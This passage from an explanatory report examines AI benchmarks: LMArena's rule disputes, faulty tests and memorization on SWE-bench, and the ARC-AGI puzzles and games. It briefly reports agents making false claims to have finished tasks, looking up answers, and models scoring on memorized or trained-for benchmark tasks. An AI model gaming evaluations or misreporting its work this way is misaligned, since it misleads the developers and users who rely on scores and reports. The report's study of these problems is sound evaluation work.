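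LMArena points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and complains that the researchers had left them out. The revised paper includes the margins, and both sides now agree that the difference between the copies was within the range of chance. But this doesn't answer the criticism that a company can choose the luckier result.

The two sides still disagree about fair access. LMArena says that under a policy it published in March 2024, any developer may test as many versions as LMArena has room for. It also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models from January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted only four from Cohere, all for their own experiments, but their count covered a shorter period, and LMArena's included models that work with images. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several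 versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear and that smaller laboratories may well not have known.

Another disagreement, over the share of open models, was mostly about definitions. LMArena put the share at 40.9 per cent and said the researchers had reported 8.8 per cent by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. In the revised paper, fully open-source models account for 8.9 per cent of the data and open-weight models for 29.7 per cent, a total of 38.6 per cent. LMArena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and said it did so to give visitors a better experience.

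### Rules and business in 2026

The organisers have since changed several rules. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 they began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often, and limited how many times the same question can count. In September 2025 they began labelling models that companies had tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes largely correct for lucky scores, but a version that companies chose for its appeal to voters will keep its advantage. Arena also now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given the margins of error.

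Under the October 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions of a model and receive the results privately. The organisers have not followed Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish every score. However, they now have a rule that would have caught Llama 4. If a model joins the leaderboard before its public release, its developer must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they are not. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Companies that test unreleased models still receive conversation data to help them improve.

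The site has become a large business. By June 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported annualised revenue of $100 million from selling detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other companies. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena therefore earns money from companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them satisfied. It also has a reason to protect the ranking, since its customers would pay little for results nobody trusted. None of the criticisms described here includes evidence that a payment changed a rating.

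Arena has also started to measure things other than preference. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard that ranks AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, by signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These signals depend less on how an answer reads, but they can be poor proxies too. One measured how quickly an agent recovered from command-line errors, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. Arena corrected this in October, and many models' scores changed.

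## SWE-bench: passing the tests and fixing the software

Visitors to Arena may vote for an answer because it reads well, whether or not it is right. Code allows a stricter check because a program can run it and test whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses this check to measure how well language models repair real software. AI companies soon began quoting its scores when they announced new models, so it became a target as well as a measure.

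### From a bug report to a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where users report bugs and programmers propose repairs. Each project's maintainers review the proposals and decide which to merge into the software.

The researchers collected about 90,000 proposals. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. These tests are short programs that run part of the software and check the result. The researchers then ran the new tests on the code before and after each repair. At least one test had to fail before the repair and pass after it, since otherwise the tests could not show that anything had changed. This left 2,294 tasks.

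One task comes from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that its kernS function crashed on (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives this report and the whole codebase as it was before the repair. On average, a SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the maintainers' repair changed 33 lines. The model edits the code without seeing the tests, and a program then runs them. Some tests check that the bug is gone, in this case by calling kernS on the same expression. The others, typically about 50, passed before the repair and check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

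### Making the Verified subset

Some of the tasks were unfair. In one, a user complained that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called "copy". The maintainers decided after some discussion to warn users that the setting was obsolete. The hidden test required the exact wording of that warning, which was not in the user's report.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. The company hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers judging each one. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2 per cent on Verified, compared with 16 per cent on the full benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so OpenAI had probably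 removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

Most of the 500 tasks are small. The developers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 more than an hour. The research group Epoch AI considers the set-up realistic, but it covers only short repairs to well-known Python projects, which are a narrow part of software engineering.

Scores rose quickly. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the full benchmark, and by August 2024 the best agent solved 20 per cent. On Verified, the record reached 74.9 per cent in 2025 and 80.9 per cent by February 2026. Later that year, scores approached 100 per cent, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

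### Tests that pass bad repairs and reject good ones

The maintainers wrote their tests to check their own repair. A model may repair the same bug differently, and the tests can then pass a bad repair or fail a good one.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026) looked for bad repairs that had passed the tests. In one task, from the web framework Django, the software must give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The maintainers' repair converts the password to text first, but their test only tried a password that was already text. As a result, 25 repairs without the conversion passed, although they would fail on a password entered as a number.

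The researchers used GPT-5 to write stricter tests. It first wrote tests for code that the repair affected but the existing tests had never run. It then wrote deliberately faulty repairs that still passed the tests, and more tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 repairs by the 30 top-ranked agents on Verified. All of these repairs had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8 per cent) failed the new ones.

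That figure is a share of passing repairs, so it is larger than the drop in scores. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, for a total of 15,000 attempts. The 2,184 repairs are 14.6 per cent of that total, so the average score fell by 14.6 percentage points. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

Stricter tests can also be unfair if they demand details specific to the maintainers' repair. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found this problem in 53, and corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Without any of the new tests for those 53 tasks, the average drop is 11.2 points. Bad repairs therefore probably accounted for between 11 and 15 points of the average agent's score.

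All 30 agents changed rank under the new tests, but a change in rank can reflect a small difference in score. The top five had been within 2.4 points of each other, and a score of 78 per cent on 500 tasks has a standard error of almost two points.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mainly concerns correct repairs that fail the tests. The company audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. One test used a function called get_annotation, a name missing from the task description, so a model that gave the function another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description had left out. For example,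 one description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, which is 59.4 per cent of those tasks and 16.4 per cent of all 500 in Verified. It chose the 138 because a strong model kept failing them, so the share of faulty tasks is probably lower among the 362 it did not audit.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

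OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automatic filter checked all 731 tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. The published percentages this time are shares of the whole public benchmark.

| Finding | Count | Percentage |
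|---|---|---|
| Passing repairs on Verified that failed stricter tests | 2,184 of 11,041 repairs | 19.8% |
| Verified tasks where at least one passing repair failed stricter tests | 251 of 500 tasks | 50.2% |
| Faulty tasks among the Verified tasks OpenAI audited | 82 of 138 tasks | 59.4% |
| The same faulty tasks as a share of all of Verified | 82 of 500 tasks | 16.4% |
| Broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks, according to the AI-assisted review | 200 of 731 tasks | 27.4% |
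| Broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks, according to the software engineers | 249 of 731 tasks | 34.1% |

Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, and in 97 of them they found bad repairs that had passed the tests.

On SWE-bench Verified, lenient tests raised scores by perhaps 11 to 15 points, while unfair tests could lower an agent's score by up to 16. These errors partly cancel out, so an average score can be roughly right even though the benchmark grades many individual repairs incorrectly.

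### Familiar tasks

A model that could not solve any of the 82 faulty tasks would score at most 83.6 per cent on Verified. A score close to 100 per cent therefore suggests that the model has information missing from the task descriptions.

OpenAI found signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, but all 31 together are worth 6.2 percentage points on Verified.

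OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The repairs had been public for years, so this is unsurprising. The answers prove that the models had seen some of the tasks before, but they do not show how much this raised the scores.

To measure that, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the Verified tasks without changing the bugs. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it to do the same thing differently. Django's QuerySet, for example, could become LedgerSuite. Across all 500 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8 to 35.6 per cent, GPT-5.1's from 44.6 to 36.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 72.8 to 66.8. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score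 fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of memorization.

The new names alone caused more than half of the drop in all three models that attempted the full set. One agent took 37 actions to repair a Django bug in the original code and 217 to make the same repair in the disguised version. It had known where to look in the original, as a programmer who had worked on Django for years would. That knowledge is useful for work on Django, but not for work on a company's private code.

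The disguise might also have made the tasks harder for a model that had never seen them. To check, the researchers disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27 per cent) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise alone does little to make tasks harder, but the check is weak. If the score had fallen by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

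A model can become familiar with the kind of task in a benchmark without having seen old public repairs. Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, its 2026 benchmark, from scratch. According to Epoch AI, it never submitted the repairs to the projects, so a model could not have learned them from the projects' public code. But once a benchmark is available, a developer can train a model on similar tasks.

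Lo and Lo's MaxxBench tests for this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updating the tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which found memorized test sets in base models, also repeated this comparison with two Chinese models.

| Model | 89 original tasks | 89 changed tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
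| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

The replication does not include a check that the changed tasks were as hard as the originals. If each change added a step that a model gets right 82 per cent of the time, whether or not it has seen the original, Kimi would score 0.838 × 0.82 = 69 per cent and DeepSeek 62 per cent, almost exactly as observed. The drops are therefore consistent with either overfitting to DeepSWE or slightly harder tasks. Giving both versions to programmers, or to a strong model trained before DeepSWE appeared, would help show whether the changed tasks are harder. Even if overfitting caused the whole drop, both models could still do most of the changed tasks.

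The evidence is more specific on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, which the instructions don't specify. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its output included all four ranges from the tests.

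They then looked for hidden rules in the model's reasoning during ordinary attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3 per cent), compared with 1 of 63 (1.6 per cent) for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When they asked the models to list their instructions and started the reasoning for them, K3.1 Pro did so on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6. An AI judge did the counting, and some of these rules may have been lucky guesses, since harmony textbooks give typical vocal ranges. But guessing doesn't easily explain the large difference between the two versions. In an earlier study, Schaeffer and Räuker edited the task to contradict a hidden rule and Kimi K3.1 kept following the rule, which is strong evidence that the rule came from training and not from the task.

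Agents have also sometimes looked up answers instead of working them out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Repairs that maintainers would accept

A repair can pass fair tests on an unfamiliar task and still not be useful, for instance if it is so badly written that nobody wants to maintain it. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers themselves judged repairs.

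Four maintainers from three of the Verified projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The repairs covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each repair or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

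Reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its repairs accepted would score 50 per cent. The models' acceptance rates were on average 35 points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

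Some of the rejected repairs were only untidy or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others did not fix the bug or broke other code, so part of this gap comes from the same weak tests that Yu and colleagues studied. The two estimates therefore overlap, and adding them together would count some failures twice.

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The study used a single agent set-up, and the maintainers could not run the automatic checks they normally use. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model tested dates from 2025, so the gap may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

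The maintainers also reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, on 27 different tasks, and found a valid repair for only one of those tasks. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that many tests reject good work, because a repair can fail an unfair test and still be bad. OpenAI looked at tasks that o3 often failed and asked whether their tests could reject a correct repair, while METR asked whether the tests had rejected a particular repair that a maintainer would have accepted.

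Bad code may also cause trouble only when somebody has to change it later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 real projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Their success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, and 14.0 points lower if the tests for all earlier tasks also had to pass. Much of the difference came from earlier failures, since two thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed at least one earlier test. A benchmark that resets the code after every task cannot measure how an agent's changes affect later work.

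### What the rising scores did track

Despite these faults, much of the rise on SWE-bench was real. Between August 2024 and the end of 2025, the best score on Verified rose 45.6 points, from GPT-4o's 33.2 per cent to 78.8 per cent. Under the stricter tests, the later agent's score fell to 62.2 per cent. Even if all of GPT-4o's repairs had passed those tests, which is unlikely, the gain would still be 29 points, or 64 per cent of the original rise. This comparison does not correct for familiarity with the tasks, but DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 66.8 per cent of the disguised tasks, twice GPT-4o's score on the undisguised ones.

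METR's maintainers also accepted more repairs from newer models. Acceptance may have risen about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this only weak evidence, because the difference depends on which models the analysis includes. METR still regards benchmarks as useful for comparing models.

Results on new tasks provide further support. GPT-5.5 scored 70 per cent on DeepSWE when the benchmark appeared, according to VentureBeat. Its tasks were longer than those on Verified and had no published repairs to memorize. In 2023 the best model could solve barely one in fifty ordinary bug reports. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 39 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. Its score on Pro may have been inflated, but longer tasks would also be harder for a small model.

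Some of the early progress came from the software around the models. Claude 2 had to write its repair from a few files that a simple search program had picked out. Later agents could explore the code, run it and correct their mistakes. On Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, the same model, GPT-4, scored 2.7 per cent with an early set-up and 28.3 per cent with a better one. The improvement is just as valuable to a programmer who uses the whole system, but not all of it came from the model.

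The scores are therefore good evidence that AI systems became much better at finding and repairing small faults in large codebases, but poor evidence of how much faster a programmer will work with them. In early 2025, when the best models solved 40 to 52 per cent of Verified, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down.

### The replacements

DeepSWE has taken over part of SWE-bench's role. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now uses it instead of SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks cover 91 projects in five languages, and its hand-written tests check what the software does instead of requiring a particular repair. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* lists it as not yet saturated, but Kimi K3.1 Pro already scores 83.8 per cent on most of its tasks, so it will probably be saturated soon. The MaxxBench results also cast some doubt on how well DeepSWE scores carry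 over to other work.

Other new benchmarks try to measure the quality of code as well as whether it works. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, grades solutions against criteria that experienced open-source maintainers wrote for deciding whether they would merge a change. A solution scores zero if it fails an essential criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score on the remaining criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8. These figures are average scores, not the percentage of solutions that maintainers would merge.

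FrontierCode 2.0 also separates models more clearly than version 1.1 did. The six models that Cognition lists for both versions scored within 8 points of each other on the old version, but their scores span almost 22 points on the new one. The model SWE-2 fell from 50.0 to 23.9 per cent. The new tasks are larger and the standards higher, so the fall does not show that anyone trained for the old version. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products.

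Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives agents short instructions like those a colleague might write, whereas SWE-Bench Pro states the requirements at length. Short instructions allow many different solutions, so another AI agent writes tests to suit each one, following recipes from experts. This avoids rejecting a solution for an unexpected function name, but the score depends partly on how well that second agent writes tests.

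Private code protects better against memorization. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, with tasks such as calculating taxes and correcting bills. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest score, at 38.8 per cent. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so one task can change a score by ten points, and outsiders cannot inspect the code to see whether the tests are fair.

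Larger tasks have also lowered scores. *SWE-Bench ProMax* has manually reviewed tests and requires agents to reorganise existing code, with changes to 11 files on average. The best model solved 41.2 per cent of the tasks. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, requires agents to rebuild a whole program. They can run the original and read its documentation but cannot see its code. An AI agent wrote the tests for this benchmark too. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers 50 tasks of the same kind, with stronger controls against duplicate tests, unreliable set-ups and unfair requirements.

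None of these benchmarks makes scores from different companies comparable. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish coding scores but say very little about the tools, instructions and number of attempts behind them. In September 2026, the published figures put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie was skeptical of this ranking.

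## ARC-AGI: a test designed to resist preparation

The replacements for SWE-bench consist of tasks that developers have not yet practised. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a benchmark on which practice should hardly help. The benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids, and each puzzle has its own rule. Two more versions have followed. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human ability.

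### Skill that developers can buy

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The same inference doesn't work for a machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 using rules and search methods that engineers had written for chess, and it could do nothing else. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind its play to the engineers.

Developers can also use training data to increase a program's skill. A program could store a huge number of game positions with a good move for each, then respond to any new position by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough positions, it would play well with almost no understanding of the game. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players at the video game Dota 2. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found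 ways to beat it reliably.

A high score on a known task therefore reveals little about a machine unless we also know how much practice and built-in knowledge it needed. Chollet concluded that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

### The definition

In Chollet's formula, each task contributes roughly

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

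and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach.

The other terms measure information. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. Priors are the share of that program the system effectively has before training, so they are 0.2 if its starting code leaves only 800 bits to find. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, as a fraction of the same 1,000 bits. Information that a slow learner has to receive repeatedly counts each time, so experience can exceed 1. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution found in neither the starting system nor the simplest program that did perfectly in training. It is zero if that simple program also works in new situations.

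Two systems might reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.4. Both have priors of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 1.8. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the first and 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2 for the second. The first is therefore four times as intelligent on this task, although an ordinary test would give them equal scores. A system that already contained the solution would get zero, because the task would require no generalization from it.

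Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet's benchmark is instead designed to limit priors and experience, and it uses the share of puzzles solved as a proxy for intelligence as he defines it.

### One puzzle

In one of Chollet's sample puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a simplified version with grids one row high. Language models usually receive the puzzles as numbers, with 0 for an empty cell, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

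| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 2 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 1 0 0 0 2 0 | 1 2 0 0 0 0 |
| Test | 2 2 0 0 0 0 1 | ? |

"Move red four cells to the right" fits only the first demonstration. "Put one red cell next to the blue one and clear the rest" fits both, but on the test it gives 0 0 0 0 0 2 1 instead of the correct 0 0 0 0 2 2 1. People find this easy because they see two touching red cells as one object and expect it to keep its shape when it moves. Generalization difficulty measures this kind of gap between a simple rule that fits the demonstrations and one that also solves the test.

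A real puzzle has about three demonstrations and uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver must work out the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

### The defences

ARC-AGI-1 had 400 training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 200 private ones. Because every puzzle has a different rule, memorising the answers to public puzzles doesn't help with the private ones. The private puzzles also had to be new to the developers, who could otherwise solve them by hand and build the solutions into their systems.

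Chollet limited the knowledge needed to solve the puzzles to what psychologists think infants have or soon develop. This includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals. Unlike the vocabulary part of an IQ test, the puzzles use no words or cultural symbols. Chollet also wanted puzzles that were hard to mass-produce, so that developers couldn't make a system skilled by training it on unlimited practice material, but this defence turned out to be the weakest.

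The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, later added another defence by accounting for cost. It runs annual contests and a leaderboard that plots each score against its cost per task. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, contest entries get about $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each, and the chart leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. Cost matters because systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field.

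But cost per task covers only the work done during the test. A model trained beforehand on a million practice puzzles may solve the real ones cheaply and look efficient on the chart. Chollet's formula would count all that practice against the model.

### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

Chollet wrote that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation puzzles without practice, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. In the first contest in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20 per cent. Its program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the demonstrations, so much of its skill came from its programmers' knowledge. Ordinary language models did worse, with GPT-4o solving about 5 per cent in 2024. In that year's contest, the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2024). The main advance was test-time training, in which a model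 trains briefly on a puzzle's demonstrations before it answers.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a much higher score for a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It solved 75.7 per cent of a semi-private set of puzzles, which the organisers use to test companies' models over the internet. It solved 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize first estimated the cost at about $20 a puzzle for the smaller run, which implies about $3,400 for the larger one, and later raised its estimates roughly tenfold.

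OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Critics objected that people solve the puzzles without such preparation, so the comparison with humans was unfair. But Chollet had explicitly assumed in his 2019 paper that test-takers could use the whole training set, partly to pick up the basic knowledge that people already have. OpenAI had therefore followed the rules, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and could not tell how much the training had helped.

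The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved 53 per cent at its medium setting, and OpenAI said it had not trained that model directly on ARC puzzles. Such training may explain only part of the earlier version's 23-point lead, because the released model also used less computing and OpenAI had tuned it for chat. Training on about 300 practice puzzles is unlikely to explain most of the jump from GPT-4o's 5 per cent. Contest teams had trained on the same puzzles for years and never got close to o3, although they had far less computing.

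### ARC-AGI-2

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps. More than 400 untrained people helped check that every puzzle was solvable. They needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as on the first version. The released o3 solved less than 3 per cent of the puzzles.

ARC Prize (2025) published these results at the end of the year.

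| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | about $30 |

Software from Poetiq, an AI company, added 23 points to Gemini's score by making the model check and revise its answers, but it cost nearly 40 times as much as using Gemini alone. Poetiq's system scores more than twice as high as NVARC's small model but costs about 150 times as much per puzzle.

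A year later, four teams passed the 85 per cent threshold for the contest's grand prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several AI agents separately wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspected and revised their answers. The system ran offline on four graphics processors within twelve hours. Frieder credits the score to many complementary engineering choices rather than to any single idea.

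### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few actions, but no instructions or stated goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists 25 public games, which are deliberately easier, and two private sets of 55 games each.

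The organisers write that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. They tested each game on ten people and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The figure is therefore the testers' combined result, and a typical person would probably fail some of the games.

Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, it gets

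level score = (h / a)²,

with a cap so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate. The baseline is the median action count of the people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if their number is even. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A system that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions therefore scores 25 per cent. If it finishes only the first level, at human speed, it scores 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. A low score can mean either that a system was stuck or that it was slow.

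At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. The next models from Anthropic and OpenAI also scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 per cent.

OpenAI thought the test's software was holding its model back. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these changes, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

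ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways and published the results in September as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning. The adapter run also cost less, about $340 a game instead of $475. The table adds the December results that Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
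|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the models used different set-ups. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8. But the title overstates the harness's role. Tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score would bring it to only about 23 per cent, so most of Astra's success must have come from the model. The adapter also preserves memory without giving advice about the games.

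It is debatable which column is the better measure. If the test is meant to show how well a system learns an unfamiliar game, making the system forget its reasoning after every move is an irrelevant handicap. But choosing what to note down is also a useful skill, and the standard set-up still separates the models, whereas the benchmark is nearly saturated with the adapter.

Tufa Labs won the offline contest, which uses the fully private games, with a score of 72.56 per cent. The $700,000 grand prize for this version remains unclaimed.

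### Practice puzzles by the million

By late 2025 the organisers believed that the first two versions had become targets. Their evidence came from Gemini 3. The prompt did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as in ARC's colour code. It had evidently seen ARC material in training.

This is limited evidence, because thousands of web pages discuss ARC and knowing the colours doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. ARC Prize wrote in 2025 that it could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose, or exactly how much it helped.

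The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer could prepare anyway. A model invents new ARC-style puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, some so close to the private ones that the model will hardly need to reason during the test. This is a more sophisticated version of Chollet's program that copies the nearest stored move. It is also benchmaxxing, since it uses none of the private puzzles.

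Contest teams openly train their systems on artificial puzzles, such as those NVARC generated for its winning system in 2025. Commercial developers say much less about their training, so outsiders don't know how much of their models' scores came from training on puzzles like these.

A private set offers little protection against this if its puzzles resemble the public ones, just as a fresh test of the four drilled skills offers little in the toy model. For the third version, the organisers therefore made the private games different from the public ones. Their official leaderboard also excluded software written specially for the benchmark, because in an early trial one such program had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another.

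### Learning to reason or filling holes

On an optimistic reading, these scores show that models are learning to reason about new problems. o3's result came just as reasoning models arrived, and the organisers point out that such models soon became useful for programming. Astra's result is stronger evidence, because the private games were unlike the public ones and Astra had to discover their goals. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game's rules and used it to plan.

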